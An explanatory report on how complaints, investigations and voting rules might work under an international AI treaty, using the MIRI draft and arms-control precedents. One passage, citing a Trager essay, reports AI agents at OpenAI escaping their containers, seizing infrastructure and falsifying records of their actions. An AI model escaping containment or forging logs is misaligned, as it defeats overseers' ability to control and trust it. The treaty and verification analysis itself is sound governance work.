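# Complaints, Investigations and Enforcement in an International AI Treaty

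## What an AI treaty would have to investigate, and what exists today

An international treaty limiting AI development would require the states that join it (its parties) to keep the training of AI models, the hardware used for it, and perhaps some kinds of research within agreed limits. As of December 2026, no AI treaty with a right of inspection is in force, so nobody has yet investigated a breach of one. Predictions of how an investigation would go have to be based on older treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons, draft AI treaties that researchers have published, and reasoning about what governments would want, all of which are weaker evidence than a record of real cases.

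Four activities are easily confused. Routine monitoring goes on all the time and involves no accusation. For example, inspectors count the chips in a declared data centre, much as nuclear inspectors check the seals at a power plant. An investigation tries to establish whether a specific suspected violation happened. A finding is the judgement that a party did or did not break a rule. Enforcement is what the other parties do in response. Verification covers all checking, whether routine or prompted by a suspicion, but not enforcement. The distinctions matter because a treaty can provide well for one activity and poorly for another. Inspectors might have excellent cameras in every declared data centre but no right to visit an undeclared warehouse. The parties might also do nothing after a correct, public finding that one of them broke a rule.

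In a full procedure, a case would pass through seven stages:

1. Suspicion. A party, a whistleblower or the treaty's own staff comes across a fact that does not fit. Often it will come from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing.
2. Clarification. Someone sends the suspected party a clarification request, a formal question with a deadline for the answer. Plenty of suspicions should end here, when the new substation turns out to feed an aluminium smelter.
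3. Complaint. A party that is not satisfied makes a formal allegation to the treaty's institutions.
4. Decision to investigate. This usually falls to an executive council, a small body of states that acts between meetings of all the parties. A default rule settles what happens if nobody musters the votes. Under an approval rule ("green light") there is no investigation unless enough members vote for it. Under a blocking rule ("red light"), which the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to challenge inspections, the investigation goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.
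5. Access. Inspectors, normally from the technical secretariat (the treaty organisation's permanent staff), get to see a site, its records or its people. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. Managed access means negotiated limits on what the inspectors may see there, so that the host can protect its secrets while they still answer the compliance question.
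6. Finding. Someone decides what the evidence shows.
7. Consequence. The parties respond, or fail to.

Real cases need not follow this order. A government may want to skip clarification if it fears that a question would give the suspect time to remove evidence. A government under suspicion can defeat the procedure by blocking a single step, and it can choose whichever is easiest to block.

### The MIRI draft

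*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft on which to test these stages. Its four authors, who also include Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft is an advocacy group's proposal, not a negotiating text. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, and they describe many of its numbers as guesses.

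The proposed treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which the authors think could take decades. Parties would promise not to develop it or permit activities that materially advance toward it.

An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body, the draft's version of a technical secretariat, would run the agreement. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can add others. It approves challenge inspections, sets policy and the budget, and appoints the Director-General, who heads the technical body. The technical body tracks chips, checks what they are used for and administers the research controls. Either Council member can veto its decisions. The Director-General may change the training limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council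 approves it.

The Council can take active decisions only by consensus. Because it also has the power to approve challenge inspections, China and the United States could apparently each veto an inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues soften this by leaving both countries free to run their own verification efforts in parallel, including intelligence gathering.

The draft sets its training limits in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. The total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a party must report the run in advance, give the technical body access to the code and data, and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10^22, anyone may train freely. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that already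 existed when the agreement began. The 10^24 threshold is low by industry standards, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

To back up the training limits, the draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips, about $500,000 for the 16 in 2025) to be in a declared, monitored facility. It sets the threshold there because a cluster of that size is too slow to be much use for a banned run. One H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision the draft uses, so 16 need roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

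By the same calculation, an investigator could be looking for something far smaller than the data centres where companies train their leading models. About 800 H100s running at half their peak speed would cross the 10^24 line in a month. That is a hundred eight-chip servers, which would fit in a modest building and hold some $25 million worth of chips at 2025 prices.

### What a violation could be

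An undeclared training run is the most obvious breach. It could take place in a hidden facility, or in a declared one where the operator passes it off as ordinary work. Under the MIRI draft, investigators would have to prove that the run exceeded a numerical limit. They would not have to prove what the operator intended, because the definitions presume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence.

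Parties to the draft must list their chip clusters within 120 days of its entry into force and update the register at least every 90 days. The presence of 800 chips in an unlisted warehouse would therefore establish a violation, even if no one had used them for training.

Banned research is much harder to establish. Scher and colleagues would prohibit some research because better algorithms weaken any limit on hardware. By the estimate they use, the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, so after three years about 30 chips could do what had taken 800. But the evidence of such research is in people's heads, notebooks and code, and an idea can be tested in small runs that nobody has to report. Scher and colleagues hope to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands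 of people have the relevant skills. They also propose a whitelist of permitted techniques for monitored runs. If an unlisted technique appeared in one of these runs, it would suggest that somebody had already done forbidden research. This would catch a careless violator, but probably not one who kept the new method away from the inspectors.

Last, a party can make a false declaration by leaving chips off the register, misdescribing a training run, or reporting working hardware as scrapped. The draft counts broken chips as working until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. A false declaration is probably the easiest breach to prove, since it only requires comparing the declaration with what it describes.

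A serious covert project would probably commit all of these violations at once, and a complainant could pick the charge with the best evidence. The violator might also be a company acting without its government's knowledge, which is a good reason to send the government a clarification request before accusing it. The draft still makes each party answerable for everyone in its jurisdiction, and a party that discovers an excessive run must halt and report it.

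### How this differs from a chemical stockpile

A state that holds tonnes of nerve agent has no innocent explanation for it, and a laboratory can identify the substance from a sample. Many industrial chemicals have both lawful and unlawful uses, but with AI chips this is the normal case. The same chips can serve customers during the day and train a forbidden model at night. Finding them in an undeclared building proves a breach of the duty to declare. If the building is declared, their presence does not show a breach, and investigators have to work out what the chips were doing.

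Hardware could narrow that gap. In the *Nautilus* interview "There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse", William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a proposal from October 2026 to stop making chips capable of training new models and to make "inference-only" chips instead, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Data centres are now full of chips that can train models, but if most of the world's chips were inference-only, a hoard of the older kind would be suspicious in itself, as a hoard of nerve agent is.

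The other difference is that the evidence is largely digital. Chips look the same after a banned run as before it. The run leaves behind code, training data, logs and the finished model, but an operator can delete, encrypt or copy all of that abroad within hours. Logs can also be forged, and not only by people. *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek edition of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, recounts how some 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their containers in spring 2026, took over part of the company's infrastructure and found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. Power consumption, purchase records and the memories of staff are harder to erase. All three can show that a building was busy, but only the staff can say what it was computing. Delay therefore probably does more damage to an AI investigation than to a chemical one,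 where residues can outlast a clean-up.

A suspected state could also do its computing abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. New American restrictions in November 2026 target both routes, so the shares may turn out lower. Even so, the evidence for a complaint against one state could easily be in another, which might not be a party to the treaty.

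### What exists in December 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The convention is legally binding. It establishes a Conference of the Parties and requires each party to report and to maintain an independent oversight mechanism at home, but it gives neither the Conference nor other parties any power to carry out inspections.

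The convention's scope would also exclude the violations described above. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It does not cover national defence at all, and it covers research and development on systems not yet available for use only if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A secret training run in a military laboratory would fall under all three exceptions. These exceptions reflect the convention's purpose, which is to protect people from harmful uses of AI rather than to limit how powerful it becomes.

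In May 2026 the leaders of the United States and China agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (President Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence") and a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both governments' statements confirmed the channel, according to a summary in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) pointed out that there was no formal AI agreement. In mid-November VOA relayed a Reuters report that the mechanism was not yet operational.

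Such a channel is for warning the other side about an accident. It could carry something like a clarification request, but neither government has published any duty to answer one or any deadline for doing so.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, but nothing in it is specific to armed forces. Neither government has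 explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even with monitoring, a complaint would fail because the two governments have not agreed on what the rule requires. The American administration has not said whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve the operation as a whole, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

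Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That position makes an international inspectorate hard to imagine under his administration, though it does not rule out a bilateral deal. He and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

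In a newer, domestic arrangement, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor the safety of their models, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report. Such auditors might one day produce records that an investigator could use, but the reported commitments give foreign governments no role.

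Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of AI development. He proposes an international standards body instead, modelled on those for finance, aviation and shipping. It would certify states that write its standards into their laws and encourage trade in AI technology only among those states. Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the essay, explains that the body would need no international inspectors inside companies. This may well be easier to negotiate, but the body would judge how well governments regulate, and national intelligence services would still have to find any hidden clusters.

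## Who may complain, and on what evidence

Anyone who finds signs of a hidden cluster can send a tip, but nobody has to act on it. A government can also send a clarification request, which the suspected party must answer but which does not accuse it of a breach. To make that accusation, the government can file a complaint, usually in the hope that the treaty's institutions will open an investigation.

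One state can also sue another, for instance at the International Court of Justice, but only if there is a dispute between them. Fact-finding under an arms control treaty doesn't require a dispute, as Ralf Trapp explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). Trapp is a chemist who advised the convention's negotiators and then worked for 13 years at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention. If an AI treaty followed this model, a party could complain about a secret training run on another continent without showing that the run had harmed it.

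### Clarification

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a party with doubts about another can question it directly. The other party must answer as soon as possible, and within ten days, with enough information to settle the doubt and an explanation of how the information does so. The two governments may also arrange a visit between themselves. Parties should try clarification first whenever possible, but they may request a challenge inspection immediately.

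A party can instead send its question through the convention's Executive Council. The Council has 24 hours to forward it, the suspected party has ten days to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the answer back. If the answer is inadequate, the asking party can request more information, and the Council may have a group of experts examine the available data. The asking party can then request a special session of the Council. If the doubt remains after 60 days, or is urgent, it can request a special session of all the parties. The Council must inform every party of any request for clarification, so this route is much more public than a direct question.

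The MIRI draft requires a suspected party to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline for an answer because digital developments spread so quickly, and they think even five days may prove too long. It would take 800 H100s a month to cross the draft's training limit. Five days is a sixth of that time, and the twelve days that a first answer can take through the Convention's Executive Council are two-fifths of it. An operator could wipe its logs within either period.

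The government often has to get the answer from a company. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which applies the chemical convention to American firms, gives them five working days to supply the information the government needs for its reply, according to BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. That is normally a calendar week, which leaves officials about three days to check the information and send it on. With a five-day treaty deadline, a company could obey a rule like this and still make its government late. Parties to the MIRI draft would therefore need shorter domestic deadlines, and AI companies would need to keep their records so that they can answer quickly.

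The draft has no formal way for one party to question another privately. A party that raises a concern has to share it with the Director-General and the Executive Council as well as the suspected party. Because the Council initially consists of the United States and China, a smaller party could not question one of them without the other seeing the question. This probably discourages the casual questions that ought to clear up most suspicions. Governments could still ask through an embassy, but no deadline would apply.

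Neither text sets an automatic penalty for failing to respond. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. That would give the deadline some force, since a missing answer is much easier to prove than a hidden cluster.

### Who may complain

Arms control treaties mostly leave complaints to governments. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. But the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, an undated government publication, reports that no challenge inspection had taken place anywhere in the world. Governments are reluctant to accuse each other, so it matters whether anyone else can start a case.

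The treaty's own institutions could also raise complaints. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, called for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. The MIRI draft would let its Executive Council propose a challenge inspection based on its own staff's analysis, without a request from a party. Those staff would still depend on governments for most of their leads, because Scher and colleagues decided against giving the technical body a full intelligence service. A government could give what it knew to the treaty organisation, which could then raise the matter in its own name. This may be the only realistic way for a small country to complain about a large one.

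The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all have votes, goes further. Under Article 24 of its constitution, an employers' association or a trade union can submit a "representation" alleging that a country is failing to observe a labour convention it has ratified. Article 26 provides for a more serious complaint, which can lead to a Commission of Inquiry. Another country that has ratified the same convention can file one, and so can any delegate to the ILO's annual conference, including those representing workers and employers. The ILO's Governing Body can also start the complaint procedure itself.

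People do use these routes. *Comparing the ILO Mechanisms*, a guide from the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), counts 252 representations, about 35 complaints and 14 Commissions of Inquiry. The count is undated and unofficial, but the contrast with the chemical convention is large. Representations can take several years, though according to FIDH's *Representations Regarding Violations of ILO Conventions*, people see them as less political and easier to achieve than a Commission of Inquiry.

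In June 2025 trade unions in 36 countries, with no government behind them, asked the ILO for a Commission of Inquiry into a wealthy state, Saudi Arabia, over its treatment of migrant workers, according to Africanews' *African trade unions want Saudi Arabia probed for worker abuse, racism* (2025). The ILO renewed a working agreement with the Saudi government the same day. The Saudis asked the Governing Body to dismiss the complaint, citing recent reforms and procedural objections. Human Rights Watch's *ILO* (2026), a joint statement with five other groups opposing dismissal, reports that the Saudis also attacked testimony because the witnesses were anonymous, and that their written response named the leader of one of the unions.

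The complaint ended in November 2026 with a framework agreement and a five-year work plan. The African trade union body that had led it called the agreement a "useful starting point" in the Nigerian Tribune's *Saudi Arabia yields to labour pressure, signs workers' rights framework*, but objected that it did too little for freedom of association. Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia/UN* (2026) called the closure premature. The unions got the government to negotiate, but they won a reform programme instead of the inquiry they had asked for. Such an agreement can be useful when the abuse is spread over millions of jobs, but it would be much less useful against a training run that finishes in a month.

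Members of the public can complain under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on access to environmental information, public participation and justice. Its Compliance Committee has nine independent members and adopted more than 90 findings on complaints from the public in just over 20 years (Bechtel, *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, 2025). Sebastian Bechtel, a lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth, considers the committee overburdened but arguably the most effective compliance mechanism of any international environmental agreement. By mid-2026 its volunteer members had a record number of cases, and many parties were failing to pay what they owed (European Environmental Bureau, *Aarhus Convention*, 2026). Some cases take years. In October 2025, the committee adopted findings on a British bill in a case numbered 2017 (Council of the EU, 2025).

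An AI treaty that gave everyone the right to a formal ruling could create the same backlog, and the delays would do much more harm. It would probably be better to accept reports from anyone and let the technical secretariat screen them and start cases on the good ones. Local residents and amateur analysts of satellite images might well notice a new substation or an unusual number of cooling units, but they would rarely know what was inside the building.

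A party can also report itself. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, a government that cannot meet its obligations despite its best efforts may write to the secretariat and explain why. The response can include technical and financial help. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that others suspect of non-compliance may ask the Executive Council to help clarify its situation.

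Self-reporting suits unintended failures, and a new treaty would have many of them. At the end of 1999, more than two years after the chemical convention took effect, almost a third of the parties' initial declarations were still missing. Trapp explains that the OPCW treated such lapses as implementation problems, offered help, and took care not to call them non-compliance. The MIRI draft sets a 120-day deadline for listing chip clusters, so late and faulty registers seem almost certain. Patience would be sensible, although it would also give a cheating government a plausible excuse for gaps in its register. A government might also report an illegal run it discovered at a private company, particularly if it expected help rather than sanctions, but it would have no such reason to report its own covert programme.

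### Whistleblowers

Evidence of a covert programme may have to come from someone inside it. The MIRI draft gives individuals no right to file a complaint, but it protects people who supply evidence for one. The protection covers anyone who in good faith gives the coalition or a party credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, or about another activity that seriously risks human extinction. The draft lists employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers, and also protects relatives and close associates who help or are at risk.

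Parties would have to prevent all retaliation against whistleblowers, from dismissal and blacklisting to prosecution and imprisonment. Non-disclosure agreements would be void to the extent that they limited whistleblowers' reports. The technical body would run confidential channels where people could report anonymously, and parties would set up compatible channels at home. Parties would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with travel documents and help in transit. Mistreating a whistleblower or revealing a protected identity without authority would itself violate the agreement.

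These promises are broad, but they would be hard to keep for an engineer at a military laboratory in a state that treats any disclosure of the laboratory's work as treason. The draft voids her non-disclosure agreement and also forbids her government to prosecute her, which is what she would fear most. However, a government that is already hiding a banned run may be willing to commit a second violation by prosecuting her. If it sits on the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, it could presumably block any response to her arrest.

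She would also have trouble finding a safe channel. The domestic one belongs to the government she wants to report. The technical body has its own channel, but another paragraph of the same article obliges it to give the United States and China everything it receives that bears on compliance, without filtering. If she is American or Chinese, her report would go to her own government. This conflicts with the duty to protect her identity, and the draft does not settle which duty prevails. Even an anonymous report could identify her if only thirty people knew the details in it. Exempting whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule would fix this, though both powers might resist letting the technical body keep evidence from them.

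Asylum would help a whistleblower only once she had left the country. A travel document from a foreign government will not get her past her own country's border guards, and her relatives may still be at home. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the 1951 Refugee Convention may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement before whistleblowing about AI clearly qualifies someone for protection. They point to a Cold War precedent, a 1949 American law that allowed the admission of up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families. Admission under that law was discretionary and depended on the person's value to American security or intelligence.

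Unlike the draft, the Aarhus Convention has a Special Rapporteur to protect people who face persecution for using their rights under the convention. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg explain that he can write to governments, publicise cases and issue a protection measure that requires a party to stop the harassment. A similar officer in an AI treaty could act without waiting for a council. The officer might well restrain a government that cared about its reputation, but probably not one prepared to try the engineer for treason.

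Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The clause therefore looks strongest against a company with hundreds of staff in a country with independent courts, and weakest against a small, vetted military team. Payment might persuade a few more people to come forward. Scher and colleagues considered it, but warn that other countries could seem to be paying citizens to defect. Payment would also reward people for inventing evidence.

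### Inspections without an accuser

A treaty could allow data to trigger an investigation when governments are unwilling to accuse a violator and insiders are afraid to. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) propose this in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, after analysing an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the violator, so verification cannot depend on a state's willingness to accuse. They cite no cases, but the record of the Chemical Weapons Convention is consistent with their claim.

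Under the proposal, a global network would collect power grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and telemetry that operators volunteer. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection. The main attraction is political, because an inspection triggered by a rule is less insulting than one triggered by an accusation, and no government has to identify itself as the accuser.

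But somebody has to decide how large an anomaly must be to set off the alarm, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that to later work. If the executive council decides, a government that wants to protect itself or an ally can argue for a threshold that will never be reached. If the technical secretariat decides, its staff are in effect choosing whom to accuse. The signal may also be faint. A hundred eight-chip servers could cross the MIRI draft's limit in a month while drawing roughly one megawatt, at about ten kilowatts each, and plenty of ordinary factories use that much. A violator would not volunteer its telemetry, and the violator's government might supply the grid data.

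False alarms would be a serious problem even if nobody falsified the data, because violations should be rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network checks 10,000 buildings in one country once a year and that five of them hide illegal clusters. The alarm flags 80% of the buildings with a hidden cluster and 2% of the buildings without one. That makes four correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so roughly one alarm in fifty is genuine. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. At that rate, inspectors would need about ten years to visit every flagged building. If they chose 20 flagged buildings at random, they would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the four clusters.

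A stricter alarm would miss more clusters. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent buildings but caught just 40% of the hidden clusters, it would produce about twelve alarms, two of them genuine. The inspectors could visit all twelve buildings, but three of the five clusters would go undetected.

It would probably work better if the alarm first triggered a clarification request. If 95% of the innocent owners in the first example could explain their electricity use, and none of the four violators could give a convincing false explanation, about ten innocent owners and the four violators would remain. Those fourteen inspections would fit within the annual limit. But the violators would have a warning and a few days to remove evidence. Sending the request automatically, with a very short deadline and a duty to preserve records, might limit the damage, though a violator may well destroy the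 records anyway.

### What a complaint must contain

The most detailed model is *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex. A request must name the state to be inspected, the point where inspectors will enter it, and the size and type of the site. It must also identify the provisions at issue, describe the suspected breach, include all appropriate information behind the suspicion, and name any observer the requesting state wants to send. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete, and helps the requesting state correct it if necessary.

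The exact location can follow later, as long as the Director-General can pass it to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. Holding it back gives the suspect less time to clean up. The requesting state should give coordinates to the nearest second if possible, which is accurate to within about 30 metres. It should also draw a perimeter at least ten metres outside any building.

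Nothing in this list requires proof of a violation. This is sensible because an inspection is meant to find out whether one occurred, and a government that had to prove its case first might have to expose its intelligence sources. The standard in the MIRI draft is "credible information about dangerous AI activities", and the Executive Council judges what is credible. An AI treaty could be more specific. A shipping record for a hundred servers, the coordinates of an unregistered building and thermal images of it running day and night should together be enough to justify a visit, but a rumour that a laboratory has found a better training method should not be.

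The chemical form also assumes there is a site. That works for a warehouse full of chips, but a banned run might be spread over rented machines in three countries, and banned research may have no fixed location at all. A form for AI complaints should let the complainant identify a company, a cloud account or a batch of chips instead. It should also require the complainant to name the rule allegedly broken. Trapp stresses that a technical finding must bear directly and unambiguously on the legal question. Thermal images can support a charge of keeping undeclared chips, but they do little to show that a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

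If states can request an inspection on honest suspicion, they can also use requests to harass one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges parties to refrain from unfounded inspection requests, and its Executive Council has 12 hours to vote down one that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. After an inspection, the Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, considers whether that state should bear some of the cost. A government that was honestly mistaken therefore faces no penalty. The charge would do little to deter a great power, though a finding of abuse might embarrass it.

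The MIRI draft relies mainly on Council approval and a limit of 20 inspections a year. The limit prevents endless harassment, but it is the same for a country with two data centres as for one with hundreds, and every wasted inspection counts towards it. Screening each complaint on its evidence would protect countries better than the limit alone.

Screening complaints by motive would be a mistake, because the people best placed to notice a violation will often be rivals or opponents of whoever committed it. The Venezuelan business group Fedecamaras had long been at odds with its government when it complained to the ILO about workers' and employers' rights to organise. VOA's *Official* reports that the ILO's Governing Body still agreed by consensus to open a Commission of Inquiry, after the government failed to confirm that a visiting ILO mission could meet the people it wanted to see.

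## Who must vote to start or stop an investigation

The ILO's Governing Body was free to reject the Venezuelan complaint, however strong the evidence. In most arms control treaties, a council of governments also decides whether a complaint leads to an investigation, and the outcome depends on the council's default rule as well as its members' opinions. Under an approval rule, the accuser needs enough votes to start the investigation, while under a blocking rule, it goes ahead unless the accused gets enough votes to stop it.

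Suppose a council has 41 members. The accuser and the accused both have seats but may not vote on the case. Of the other 39 members, 16 want an investigation, eight oppose it and 15 abstain. The same votes then produce different results under different rules:

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by two-thirds of all members | 28 in favour | No investigation |
| Approval by a majority of all members | 21 in favour | No investigation |
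| Approval by two-thirds of the votes cast for or against | 16 of 24 in favour | Investigation |
| Blocking by three-quarters of all members | 31 against | Investigation |

The abstentions account for the difference. When a treaty requires a share of all members, abstaining counts against the side that must reach that share. This helps the accused under an approval rule and the accuser under a blocking rule. Absence has the same effect. Abstaining is neutral only if the treaty counts just the votes cast for or against. In this example, the investigation would go ahead under the blocking rule even if all 15 abstainers joined the opponents, because their 23 votes would still be eight short of the number needed to block it.

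### Two treaties with opposite defaults

The last row of the table is the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for challenge inspections. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all 41 members of the Executive Council (31) vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. If both have seats, 31 of the remaining 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of them vote the other way, abstain or are absent. The Council's discussions may not delay the inspection, and the technical secretariat prepares for it in the meantime.

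In a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, concludes that under this rule an inspection would follow almost automatically from a request. He also expects the rule to change what governments argue about, because the Council may stop a request only if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Opponents would have to show that the request had one of these faults, but the accuser would not have to show that a violation was likely. The voting rule therefore affects how much evidence a complaint needs in practice, whatever the official form requires.

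For most other matters of substance, the same Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes in favour. According to an explanation that Trapp cites, the drafters did not require consensus because possible violations call for prompt decisions, which a single government could easily have held up.

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), which is not in force, sets the opposite default from the chemical convention. An on-site inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members voted for it within 96 hours of the request. The accuser and the accused could join the discussion but not vote. If both had seats, 20 of the other 49 members could defeat the request by voting against it, abstaining or staying away.

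The treaty divides the 51 seats among six regions, and the three largest groups have ten, ten and nine. Together they hold 29, one short of the 30 votes needed, so an accuser would need support from at least four regions. A government with reliable allies in several regions would be fairly safe.

Once an inspection is under way, it continues by default. The inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the inspection goes on unless a majority of all members (26) votes within 72 hours to end it. If 20 members supported the inspection, five opposed it and 24 abstained, the council could not end it, even though 20 votes would not have been enough to approve it.

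More intrusive work requires further votes. A majority of all members must approve drilling or any extension of the inspection beyond 60 days. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two-thirds of all members reject the recommendation. An AI treaty could similarly require members to approve some steps and let others take effect unless members reject them.

### How often governments abstain

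*OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), provides some evidence of how governments vote when another government is accused. FDD is a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Russia. The memo advises the American government on winning votes and judges other countries' votes by whether they helped the United States and its partners. Its figures are useful, but a vote it calls "adverse" was not necessarily wrong on the evidence.

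FDD examined the 29 publicly recorded votes at the chemical weapons organisation between October 2018 and March 2021. It counted 27 habitual opponents and 38 frequent abstainers among the 193 member states. If the 41-seat council had the same mix, it would have about six opponents and eight abstainers. That would leave 27 dependable votes, one fewer than an ordinary decision requires. But blocking a challenge inspection takes 31 votes, and the opponents would have only 14 even if every abstainer joined them.

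This projection is crude, because regional groups fill the council seats and the same government may vote differently on a new case. The council did pass a decision in July 2020 giving Syria 90 days to show it was complying. FDD itself thinks the two-thirds rule has served the organisation fairly well, since many other international bodies let a small minority or a single member block a decision. In the conference of all member states, abstentions matter less because only votes for and against count. If the 128 remaining states all voted in favour and the 27 opponents against, the proposal would win 83% of the votes cast.

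FDD also credits the open ballot, which puts each government's choice on record. The effect of this publicity probably depends on whether an investigation goes ahead by default. An approval rule requires dozens of governments to publicly side against the accused to start an investigation, while a blocking rule requires dozens to publicly protect the accused to stop one. Many governments would prefer to do neither, which gives an advantage to the side that needs no votes.

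An approval rule can stop bad proposals as well as good ones. In April 2018, after the poisoning of the former double agent Sergei Skripal in England, Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain, which Britain called "ludicrous". Six members of the chemical weapons council voted in favour, 15 voted against, and 17 abstained. Fifteen votes would have been less than half the number needed to block a challenge inspection. But a challenge inspection would have sent the organisation's own inspectors, while Russia wanted its officials to help investigate a crime that Britain blamed on Russia.

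### The Security Council, trade panels and the ILO

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Under its Article VI, a party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, which may open an investigation. Under this approval rule, a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can also veto it. No party had used Article VI before autumn 2022, according to Security Council Report (2022), an organisation that follows the Council's work.

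Russia then alleged that the United States and Ukraine had broken the convention. It had already made such accusations in international forums for months (Arms Control Association, *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States*, 2022). The UN's disarmament office said it was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia's draft resolution would have created a commission of all 15 Council members, so both the accuser and one of the accused would have been investigators (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint*). Some members objected that the draft did not spell out the commission's powers, although it would set a precedent for later cases.

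On November 2, Russia and China voted for the draft, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. It failed because it received only two of the nine votes it needed, as reported in The New Daily's *UN denies Russian bid for bioweapons probe* (2022). The three Western votes would have vetoed it even if it had received nine.

If the same 15 governments had been using the chemical convention's blocking rule, stopping the investigation would have taken 12 votes, which is three-quarters of 15, rounded up. Russia and the United States would have been barred from voting, leaving 13 members. China, one of the 13, supported the investigation, so Britain, France and all ten abstainers would have had to vote to stop it.

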